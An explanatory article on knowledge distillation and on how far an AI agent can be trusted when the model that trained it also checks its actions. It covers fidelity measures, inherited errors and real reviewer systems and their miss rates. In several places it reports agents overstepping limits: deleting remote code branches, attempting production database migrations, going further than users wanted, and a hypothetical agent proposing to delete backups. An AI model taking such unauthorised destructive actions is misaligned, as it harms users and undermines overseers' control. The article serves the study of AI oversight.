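# Inherited errors when an AI agent is checked by the AI advisor that trained it

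## What does it mean for an AI agent to be checked by its own teacher?

Developers of AI systems often train one model, the student, to imitate examples supplied by another, the teacher. This method is inexpensive and gives a small model much of the ability of a large one. Sometimes the student is an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human oversight, and its developer wants something to check its actions before they take effect. The large model that taught the agent is an obvious candidate, and in that role it becomes the agent's advisor as well as its teacher. But the agent may have learned its mistakes from this same model, so it is unclear how far the developer can trust the advisor's approval.

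For example, a company with a few hundred servers might have a large model write several thousand worked examples of server maintenance, then train a smaller model on them. Each example contains a problem, the commands that solve it and the reasoning in between. The smaller model now runs the servers. It can restart a program or move a file on its own, but before running any irreversible command it must describe the situation to the large model and wait for approval. The large model tends to treat any storage volume (a virtual disk) that no server is using as a leftover, but at this company those volumes hold the backups. A few dozen of the worked examples free up space by deleting unused volumes, and nobody notices. Months later a disk fills up, and the smaller model asks the large model for approval to delete the backups.

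The company is invented, but Anthropic, an AI developer, lists similar real mistakes from its internal log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another tried to run migrations against a production database.

### Weights, distillation and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which store everything it has learned. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability.

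Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's output. In one form the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose that after the words "The disk is full, so the next step is to" the large model gives 60% to "list", 30% to "delete" and 10% to everything else. Training pushes the student towards the same numbers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the quantity to be minimised at each step as

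$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) is the student's. The term H(q) measures how spread out the teacher's own probabilities are, and the student cannot change it. Only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can shrink, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. If "delete" is the wrong move, the student still learns to give it 30%, unless the developer adds correct labels from another source to the training.

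In the other form, which the server company used, the teacher writes whole answers and the student learns to predict them token by token. On average, this aims at the same target as matching the probabilities, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Written answers also let the developer throw out bad ones. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a student on a teacher's solutions to geometry problems, using an answer key to keep only those with the right final answer, about 55% of them. The server company has no answer key for whether a volume was safe to delete, and if it asks the large model to filter the answers, those that show the bad habit will get through.

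Both forms are limited because the student practises only on situations the teacher got into. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own answers while the teacher scores every token. The student is penalised more for tokens the teacher would have been less likely to write at that point. Thinking Machines compared ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play chess, and the on-policy kind to having a teacher grade each of your own moves. The method matters for later checks because it trains the student towards something close to the teacher's approval. When the finished agent asks that teacher to check a command, the teacher is judging a model already trained to score well with it. The check is related to the training score but not identical to it, because the score reflects how likely the teacher was to write each token, while the check is a judgement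 on the command.

In fine-tuning from the teacher, the developer instead copies the teacher's weights and trains the copy further. (Engineers also use "fine-tuning" for any further training on a chosen dataset, including answers that a teacher wrote, so a student can be fine-tuned without having held the teacher's weights.) According to *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning preserves the original model's internal representations, while distillation transfers the mapping from inputs to outputs and leaves the student with different internals. A copy can therefore carry over things that no training example showed. It also normally stays as large and as expensive to run as the original, so the server company, which wanted something cheap, chose distillation.

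### The loop

For the server agent, the whole arrangement runs as follows:

1. The large model writes the worked examples.
2. The company trains the small model to reproduce them.
3. The small model, now an agent, works on the servers until it reaches a command that it cannot undo.
4. It sends the large model the situation and the command it proposes.
5. The large model approves or objects, and the agent goes ahead or looks for another way.

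Asking at step 4 resembles deference, a policy in which an agent asks an advisor, or hands over the decision, when it is unsure. The server agent follows a stricter rule and must ask before every irreversible command, however sure it is. This helps because an agent that learned from dozens of confident examples that unattached volumes are leftovers has no reason to be unsure about deleting one. Any formal guarantee for deference has to deal with this difficulty.

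The check is almost circular because steps 1 and 5 use the same weights. Whatever led the large model to write deletions into its examples is still present when the agent consults it about a deletion. The same problem arises in accounting when a firm audits its own earlier work.

The advisor may still catch the agent's mistakes. Writing a training example about an imaginary company is a different task from judging a command at a real one, and a model may be better at judging. The advisor also has evidence it lacked when it wrote the examples. By the time the agent consults it, the agent has listed the volumes, and one of them may be named "nightly-backup". The agent is also never a perfect copy of the advisor. How closely they agree varies from case to case, and the agent's other training, before and after the distillation, came from elsewhere.

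### Where a student's mistakes come from

The proposal to delete the backups is an inherited error, a mistake the student makes because it learned it from the teacher. Yang and colleagues measured something of this kind in their geometry experiment. The teacher failed to finish 22% of its solutions within the permitted length. On the 109 test problems the teacher left unfinished, the student finished 35% before on-policy distillation and 20% after. On the other 391, the student's rate rose from 73% to 75%. So the training made the student worse on the problems where the teacher was weak. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the teacher caused this, since they have not repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to finish. But difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the decline, because the student tackled the same problems before and after training.

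*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the case of the server agent, in which students learned from the recorded work of a teacher agent with a destructive habit. When teacher and student were both Llama models with 8 billion weights, the student showed the habit in 35.5% of trials on average, against a baseline of 1.2%. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

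The value of the check depends on whether the advisor would make the same mistakes as the student. It matters little whether the student learned a mistake from the advisor or both models picked it up separately, say from the same web pages.

An imitation slip is a mistake the student makes where the teacher would have been right. The server agent might confuse two volumes with similar names, which the large model would have told apart. Slips tend to accumulate on long tasks, because one wrong step takes the student into situations its training examples never covered. Song and Zheng cite a classic result about the worst case. If an imitator errs at a small rate ε in the situations its expert visits, its performance over a task of T steps can fall short of the expert's by an amount proportional to εT², so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the shortfall.

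An advisor that knows better than the agent has a good chance of catching its mistake, but can still miss it. Thinking Machines published an example with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A small model treated it as plain arithmetic. A much larger model of the same family, which answers the question correctly, then scored the small model's text token by token. It penalised the phrases that led the reasoning astray but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it. The same could happen with the server agent's advisor. If the agent mixed up the volumes forty steps ago, the deletion at the end of the record looks like the sensible next step. An advisor asked for an explicit verdict may do better than token scores suggest, but Song and Zheng also warn that a capable teacher can mislead once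 the student has gone wrong.

The remaining source is later training. Suppose the company trains its agent further on old repair tickets. Thinking Machines did something similar with an 8-billion-weight model and its own internal documents. The model's score on a test of company knowledge rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% ordinary chat data mixed in, the instruction score fell only to 79%. Thinking Machines then used the earlier version of the model as the teacher in a round of on-policy distillation, which raised that score to 83%. The earlier version could repair the damage because it had never gone through the document training. An advisor that has not gone through its agent's later training is similarly well placed to repair such damage.

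The advisor can also reintroduce an error that the agent has corrected. Suppose the agent learns from repair tickets that unattached volumes hold backups, but the advisor still treats them as safe to delete. Consulting the advisor could then persuade the agent to delete them after all.

Improving the agent's imitation of its advisor removes slips first. A growing share of the remaining errors are then inherited, the kind the advisor is least likely to see.

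### Arrangements in use in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each described large parts of this loop in their own products. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it wrote that Claude produces many kinds of training data, including model responses and rankings of possible responses, and that all of this data can be used to train future versions of Claude.

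Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool in April that lets a smaller Claude model, Haiku or Sonnet, do the work and consult the larger Opus when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. Opus returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. With an Opus advisor, Haiku's score on a web-research test rose from 19.7% to 41.2%, so a larger model from the same family can add something. Anthropic's technical page, *Advisor tool*, explains that the smaller model decides when to consult and sends an empty request. Anthropic's server forwards the full record of the work so far, the advisor reads it without any tools of its own, and only its advice goes back to the smaller model. If the call fails, the smaller model carries on without advice, so by default the tool offers guidance but cannot block a command. For some coding work, though, Anthropic suggests an instruction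 much like the server company's rule, which tells the smaller model to consult the advisor, as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment", before the first command that changes anything.

Anthropic's guide for its programming agent Claude Code, *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, also allows a model to consult its equal. It recommends an Opus advisor for an Opus agent on high-stakes tasks "where an independent check matters more than cost". How independent the check is depends on what the two models share, but the guide matches models by capability, without reference to their training history. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ties between a model that generates training data and a model that judges the result: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The server company's arrangement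 has the closest tie, since one model does both jobs. Anthropic's pages establish the loosest tie, a shared family.

OpenAI has published a little more about how its reviewers are related to the agents they check. It trained a code reviewer "as part of" two of its programming models, gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max, and this reviewer automatically checks every code change proposed inside the company. Writing and reviewing thus came out of the same models' training, though that does not make one the teacher of the other. A second system decides whether OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this second reviewer "is itself a Codex agent" with a narrower job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it approved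 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. The first figure is not evidence that the reviewer is independent, because a reviewer that shared all of the agent's blind spots would also approve nearly everything.

Anthropic's counterpart is auto mode, in which a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6 examined Claude Code's riskier commands before they ran. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts of a coding session. The testers, who had no ties to the agent, stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. A checker related to the agent can therefore catch more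 by reading every command than an unrelated checker who has stopped reading them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The harder test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier Anthropic described earlier in the year missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it, which was the same mistake the agent had made. Their shared origin could explain this, but so could ambiguous requests that would mislead any reviewer. The published results don't include a reviewer from another developer on the same 52 actions.

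## How closely does a distilled student agree with its teacher?

Fidelity measures how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, whether or not those predictions are correct. If the server agent were an exact copy of its advisor, every mistake it made would be an inherited error. Distilled image and text classifiers usually give the same answer as their teachers on about 75% to 90% of new examples. Much of an advisor's chance of catching a mistake comes from the examples where the two disagree, but these also include the cases where the agent is right and the advisor is wrong.

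### Two measures of fidelity

Later studies of fidelity build on the work of Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, who used two measures. Top-1 agreement is the share of examples on which both models have the same first choice:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_a q_i(a) = \arg\max_a \pi_i(a)\}$$

Here q is again the teacher's probability and π the student's, and each example counts as 1 if the most probable answers coincide and 0 if they don't. The average predictive KL divergence compares all the probabilities:

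$$\text{average KL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a q_i(a)\ln\frac{q_i(a)}{\pi_i(a)}$$

Again, zero means a perfect match. Suppose the server company asks both models whether to keep or delete three volumes:

| Volume | Teacher's probability of "delete" | Student's probability of "delete" | Same first choice? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | yes | 0.226 |
| B | 80% | 80% | yes | 0.000 |
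| C | 45% | 55% | no | 0.020 |

Top-1 agreement is two out of three, or 67%, and the average divergence is 0.082. The models make different choices only on volume C, where their probabilities are nearly the same. On volume A they make the same choice, but the divergence is eleven times as large as on volume C. If the agent picks its actions at random according to its probabilities, as language models often do, it would delete volume A in 40% of attempts.

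The perfect match on volume B is an inherited error if that volume holds the backups.

### Agreement without copying

Two models can agree often just because both are usually right. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 55 correctly. They can agree on at most 60: the 55 that the weaker model gets right and the 5 that the stronger one gets wrong. A third model that answers 75 correctly must agree with the strongest on at least 70, because at least that many of their correct answers overlap. Stanton and colleagues use these numbers to show that the third model can look like a better copy of the strongest than the second does, even when all three learned separately.

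As a control, they distilled a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher, then checked how often it agreed with the first teacher. Only the amount by which the first student agreed more often than the control is evidence of copying. In experiments where the teacher was a group of five image classifiers, this difference was often small.

A cheaper correction is to subtract the agreement expected by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020. It starts from the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, written c<sub>obs</sub>. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected share is

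$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and error consistency is the excess over this, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Both would miss only 1 question in 100, and k would be 0. If a teacher and student with the same accuracy are both right or both wrong on 94% of questions, they both miss 7 in 100, and k is 0.67. Raw agreement is only 12 percentage points higher, but the teacher also misses 70% of the questions the student misses, compared with 10% for unrelated models.

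The measure requires an answer key, which the server company lacks. It also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, which is a problem on multiple-choice tests but not when the only choices are to keep or delete. Goel and colleagues designed a variant, CAPA, that counts only identical answers as agreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so two unrelated models can score well above zero on error consistency, which also assumes that unrelated models make their mistakes at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. For distillation, a second student trained by an unrelated teacher serves the same purpose.

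### Why students fall short of a perfect match

Stanton and colleagues began with a case where distillation works as expected. They trained a teacher, the small network LeNet-5, on only 200 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and it classified about 85% of test digits correctly. They then trained a student network of the same design on the teacher's outputs, using all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 698,000 more images of handwritten characters. With enough examples, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

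The result was very different for ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The student again had the same design as the teacher, so it could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly by arriving at the same weights. Agreement on test images rose as Stanton and colleagues added artificial photographs to the training set, but it stayed below 80% even with the largest set. The student also became less accurate as it agreed more with the teacher. With less data it had been more accurate than the teacher, whereas a perfect copy would have been only as accurate.

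They then tested several explanations:

- **Capacity.** The student already had as much capacity as its teacher. When the teacher was a group of networks, making the student twice as deep added only two or three points of agreement.
- **Architecture and subject matter.** VGG networks, which have a different design, reached at most 85%. A single teacher and student agreed on 85.5% of images in the much larger ImageNet collection and on 86.5% of film reviews from IMDB, which they had to classify as positive or negative.
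- **Training data.** With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best way of altering and blending the training images gave 86% agreement, against 84.5% for simple flips and crops. Using photographs that the teacher had never seen helped slightly, but agreement still peaked at around 85%.
- **Optimisation.** Students often failed to match the teacher even on the examples they trained on. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after the usual 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000.

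The last explanation held up best. To test it, Stanton and colleagues started students from a mixture of random weights and the trained teacher's weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, training settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its own training made no difference, with test agreement of 77.1% compared with 77.2% from a random start.

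An agent that starts from weights unrelated to its advisor's may still differ from the advisor however long the developer trains it. This difference comes from imperfect training, and nobody chose where it occurs. An agent fine-tuned from a copy of its advisor's weights starts out agreeing with it completely.

More data doesn't seem to make a student agree fully with its teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained student image classifiers on datasets ranging from 2% to 20 times the size of their teachers' training sets. As the dataset grew, agreement on training data and agreement on test data converged to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. They warn that they had not tuned the training settings for these runs, so better settings might have raised agreement.

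### Does a more faithful student perform better?

If students with higher test scores also agreed more closely with their teachers, a developer could judge fidelity from those scores, which are easy to obtain. Two studies from 2025 reached opposite results on whether they do.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between how much distillation improved a student's accuracy and how closely the student agreed with its teacher. They trained students in pairs, one on the teacher's probabilities and one on ordinary labels. With about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, the student trained on labels scored 35% and the distilled student 61%. With all the data, the scores were 74% and 77%. The result probably differs from that of Stanton and colleagues because a student with little data has much to learn from a teacher trained on about ten times as much, while a student with the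 same data and design as its teacher has little to gain from copying it.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports mostly weak correlations between how closely a student language model agrees with its teacher and how well it performs. The students were Qwen and Llama models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. The correlation was negative on all six mathematics tests but statistically significant on only two, and it was not significant on any of the eight tests of common sense. "Performance" appears to mean the gain from distillation, because the paper says that performance falls as models get larger, although its larger students score higher. The smallest students gained most, regardless of how closely they agreed with the teacher, so combining students of different sizes could hide a correlation that exists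 among students of the same size.

A student can also come to agree with its teacher more often by getting more answers right, without copying the teacher. After distillation, the student with 0.5 billion weights gave the same final answer as its 14-billion-weight teacher on 82% of simple addition and subtraction problems, up from 71% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these problems also rose, from 75% to between 78% and 84%, depending on the method of distillation. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school problems, the two models agreed on 35% of answers, and the student was right on between 28% and 36%. Because agreement stayed so close to accuracy, the two models probably agreed mainly when both were right.

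Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much wording the student's and teacher's written reasoning shared. This overlap was no better a guide to performance. In one example, the student followed the teacher's steps closely but calculated 28 × 4 as 56. In another, it reached the right answer by a completely different method.

A test score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring agreement directly, on decisions like those the agent will face.

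### Language models distilled on-policy

Recent studies of on-policy distillation mostly measure agreement one token at a time. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the student's and teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each step. When a student with 1.5 billion weights learned successfully, the overlap between the two lists rose from about 72% to above 91%. The shared tokens carried between 97% and 99% of the total probability. With another teacher, slightly stronger at mathematics, the overlap barely changed and the student didn't improve.

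*RL Starts before RL* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a larger pair, Qwen3-8B and its teacher Qwen3-32B. After on-policy distillation, the student's first choice matched the teacher's for 93.8% of tokens, compared with 94.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. But on a measure related to the KL divergence, the fine-tuned student was further from the teacher, at 0.0172 compared with 0.0147 for the distilled student. The fine-tuned student's score was almost the same as the original student's 0.0170. As with volumes A and C, which student looks closer to the teacher depends on the measure. For a similar pair of models that also read images, first choices matched for about 84% of tokens after either method.

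These percentages are higher than the 77% for ResNet-20, but much of any text is easy to predict, so even an unrelated model would choose many of the same tokens. Testing a second student, trained by a different teacher, would show how many. Small differences also add up over a passage. If the models disagreed at random on 6% of tokens, their first choices would match throughout only about one in 500 passages of 100 tokens. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) therefore calls next-token agreement a local notion of fidelity and compares complete responses instead. Many of the passages that differed could still lead to the same command, so the useful figure for the server company would be how often the two models choose the same command in the same situation.

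Agreement on text written by the student can rise as the student gets worse. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) call this spurious agreement. Their student kept a high overlap with its teacher while its answers grew longer and more repetitive. Once a passage has repeated the same sentence several times, any competent model will predict that sentence again, so teacher and student agree. In *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), the students with the worst repetition scored highest on some measures of agreement for two of the model pairs. A better test in such cases is how well the student predicts text written by the teacher, because the student cannot improve that score by repeating itself.

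Zhang and colleagues also explain why some differences survive the training. In the common form of on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only the token that the student wrote. If the student gave that token a probability p, the training step changes the probability by an amount roughly proportional to p(1 − p)². For the same gap between the two models' log-probabilities, a probability of 0.1% therefore changes about 150 times less than one of 30%. The student also seldom writes such an unlikely token, so the teacher seldom scores it. If the teacher looks inside a volume before deleting it and the student almost never does, this training may fail to pass on the habit.

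When the training works, it can greatly narrow the gap between student and teacher. Yang and colleagues used on-policy distillation on questions about charts and cut the average divergence per token from 0.41 to 0.15. They note that this measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness.

### What the disagreements contain

An imperfect copy retains some independence from its teacher, but part of that independence consists of new mistakes. The film reviews give a rough idea of the proportions. With only two possible labels, it is possible to work out from the accuracies and the agreement how the mistakes must have been distributed. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews, the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. For every 100 reviews, that gives:

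| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | 73.1 | 6.3 |
| **Teacher wrong** | 7.3 | 13.4 |

Error consistency is 0.58. If the mistakes had been unrelated, both models would have been wrong on about 4 reviews instead of 13. Some of the excess must come from reviews that are hard for any model, but we can't tell how much without a second student.

The teacher and student disagreed on 13.5 reviews, and the student was wrong on nearly half of them. If the teacher had checked the student's labels by comparing them with its own, it would have caught those 6.3 mistakes, missed 13.4 others and objected to 7.3 correct labels. A real advisor might do better if asked to judge the student's labels instead of choosing its own.

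Closer imitation would shrink both kinds of disagreement. Whether that makes the student more accurate depends on how good the teacher is. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied models that identify sprays of particles produced in a collider. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of models, cutting the divergence by more than half on average. It also removed many more mistakes than it added. But on examples where a student trained without the teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes.

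In the film-review experiment, the student's error rate was 19.6% and the teacher's was 20.6%. The teacher shared 68% of the student's mistakes. A perfect copy of the teacher would have made slightly more mistakes than the student, and the teacher would have shared all of them. On ImageNet, a teacher made up of five networks was 76.7% accurate and its student 75.6%. A perfect copy would have been about one point more accurate than that student, but the teacher would still have shared all of its mistakes.

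## Which of the teacher's mistakes does the student copy?

In the film-review experiment, the student repeated about 65% of its teacher's mistakes. Whether a student repeats a mistake depends largely on whether the mistake follows a pattern the student can learn. Random mistakes tend to average out over many training examples, but the student can learn a systematic mistake as if it were a rule.

### Random and systematic mistakes

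Suppose the large model labels 1,000 storage volumes "keep" or "delete" and gets 200 of them wrong. The volumes come in five kinds, 200 of each, and for each kind the small model learns whichever label the large model gave more often.

| Kind of volume | Wrong labels if mistakes are random | Wrong labels if mistakes are systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | about 40 | 0 |
| Customer files | about 40 | 0 |
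| Old logs | about 40 | 0 |
| Test data | about 40 | 0 |
| Backups | about 40 | 200 |
| **Small model's error rate** | **0%** | **20%** |

The large model is 80% accurate in both columns. If its mistakes are random, right labels outnumber wrong ones by about four to one for every kind of volume, and the small model learns all five correctly. If the mistakes all concern backups, the small model learns to delete backups, however many examples it sees. More examples do help when the mistakes are random. With 5 examples of a kind, wrong labels would outnumber right ones about 6% of the time, and with 25 examples about once in 2,700.

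Even random mistakes can affect the student. A student that closely matches its training labels will give the wrong label a probability of about 20% for every kind of volume, so the mistakes average out only if the student always takes the most probable action.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared a teacher's own mistakes with random ones at equal accuracy. They took the internal features that a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family computes for a set of science questions. The teachers were simple classifiers that used only some of these features, and the student used all of them, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly. A student trained on a teacher's labels was hardly more accurate than the teacher, and it agreed with the teacher much more often than the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped enough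 of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels. In a third test, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it had copied the teacher's own mistakes but not the random ones.

Whether a mistake is systematic also depends on the student. If the small model can't detect what the mislabelled volumes have in common, their labels are effectively random for it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses this for students that learn linearly, for example by training only the last layer of a network. In the simplest case, the student copies in full the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. Equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students that are better or worse than they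 are. In one example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5, and the student's is 6 if it can represent the larger part of their error and 3 if it can't.

### Extra agreement on the teacher's mistakes

Outside such constructed cases, a student may share a mistake with its teacher only because the question is hard. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, separated copying from coincidence by training 4,189 models on images, sound and text. Most of the students had the same design as their teacher and started from the weights the teacher had before its own training, so they could in principle have become exact copies. The students learned from a blend of the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, with the teacher's share, α, set at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. There were two controls:

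- An independent model learned from the labels alone. It had the same starting weights as the teacher but saw the examples in a different order.
- Another model learned from the same kind of blend, but with an equal probability for every category in place of the teacher's probabilities. This keeps any benefit of softer training targets and removes everything specific to the teacher.

Mason-Williams and colleagues then divided the test items into those the teacher got right and those it got wrong, and measured the extra agreement in each group:

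$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control})$$

Here A is the share of items in the group on which a model gives the teacher's answer. The paper calls the result negative asymmetric transfer if Δ<sub>wrong</sub> is larger than Δ<sub>right</sub>. It reports this result repeatedly in images, sound and text, wherever students resembled their teachers substantially more than the controls did.

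The clearest comparison used TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The first set of teachers classified 99.98% of their training images correctly but only about 61% of new ones. At α = 0.9, their students agreed with them on mistakes only about 0.2 percentage points more often than the controls did. Mason-Williams and colleagues then trained new teachers on randomly distorted versions of the images. These teachers got about 64% of new images right but only 84% of their training images. The extra agreement on mistakes rose to about 12 points. The extra agreement on correct answers was much smaller, roughly 2 or 3 points judging by the overall figures for one teacher. That teacher's students were hardly more accurate than the independent control (64.2% against 64.0%), so they made about as many mistakes, but they shared more of those mistakes with the teacher.

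The better teachers passed on more mistakes because a student learns only from its teacher's outputs on the training examples. The first teachers had memorised the correct labels for those images, so they made almost no mistakes for a student to copy. The server company's large model was never trained on the right answers for the company's volumes, so in this respect it is closer to the better teachers.

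The formula for the training step shows how a mistake gets across. Let z<sub>k</sub> be the student's raw score for answer k, before the network converts scores to probabilities. Let y<sub>k</sub> be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, with q and π again the teacher's and student's probabilities. The slope of the training loss L is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = (1-\alpha)(\pi_k - y_k) + \alpha(\pi_k - q_k)$$

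Training raises the score for answer k when π<sub>k</sub> is below (1 − α)y<sub>k</sub> + αq<sub>k</sub> and lowers it when π<sub>k</sub> is above, until the two are equal. For a wrong answer, y<sub>k</sub> is 0, so the target is αq<sub>k</sub>. Suppose the right label for a volume is "keep" and the teacher gives "delete" a probability of 80%. The student's target for "delete" is then 8% when α is 0.1, 40% when α is 0.5, and 72% when α is 0.9. With two possible answers, the student ends up preferring the wrong one whenever αq<sub>k</sub> is above one half. A company with no labels of its own has α = 1.

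Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PCoreSet*, use the same blend to prove that a student's predictions cluster around the same points as its teacher's, but shifted towards the true label in proportion to the label's weight. Their proof assumes that the student fits the blend closely, which students often fail to do. In a test with image classifiers, the distilled students' predictions still lay closer to the expected points than those of students trained on labels alone.

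A planted mistake behaved much as the formula predicts. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare's text with every "the" changed to "tha", then used it as a teacher. They counted how its students completed words beginning with "th":

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Student, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |
| Student, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Student, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
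| Independent control | 106 | 665 |

The control's 106 presumably come from words like "that". A student that relied mostly on the teacher copied nearly all of the misspelling, while one that relied mostly on the labels copied none of it.

Part of the asymmetry between the teacher's mistakes and its correct answers is a ceiling effect. Where the teacher is right, a control learns the same answer from the labels, which leaves little agreement for the teacher to add. For the TinyImageNet teacher described above, the published figures imply that the independent control agreed with it on about 85% or more of the images the teacher got right, and on at most 73% of those it got wrong. The results therefore don't show that students prefer to copy mistakes. But the student still shares those mistakes, which is a problem for anyone relying on the teacher as a checker.

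Other experiments showed little transfer of any kind. A larger teacher passed almost nothing measurable to a smaller student on the undistorted TinyImageNet images. On photographs of house numbers, transfer was clearest from the teacher that fitted its training labels worst and mostly absent from the one that fitted them best. The most accurate image classifiers were often those trained with equal probabilities for every category. With the distorted images, these classifiers reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled students, so some of the benefit that people attribute to a teacher's knowledge may come from softer targets.

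With text, by contrast, distillation beat both controls on the unaltered Shakespeare. The student's extra agreement with the teacher reached 10 points on the teacher's mistakes, but just over 2 points on its correct answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that softens the teacher's probabilities further, reduced both figures but did not remove the gap between them. But these were tiny models that predicted one character at a time, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a model big enough to run servers.

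### Unfinished answers in on-policy distillation

Yang and colleagues studied a fault that nobody had planted, in models much closer to those in use. They compared on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on the teacher's filtered solutions, using a student with 2 billion weights and a teacher with 8 billion. The teacher finished 99% of its solutions to chart questions but only 78% of those to geometry problems.

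On charts, the on-policy student scored 82.6% with 300 training questions, close to the 84.0% that fine-tuning reached with 3,000. On geometry, with 900 problems, it scored 40.2%, compared with 48.1% for fine-tuning. Of that 7.9-point gap, 6.6 points came from problems that only one of the two students finished.

Yang and colleagues also applied on-policy distillation from the same teacher to a student that had already learned, through fine-tuning, to finish 76% of its geometry solutions. Its rate fell to 62%. Most of the drop came within the first 40 training steps, by which point the student was finishing no more of its attempts than one that had never had the fine-tuning.

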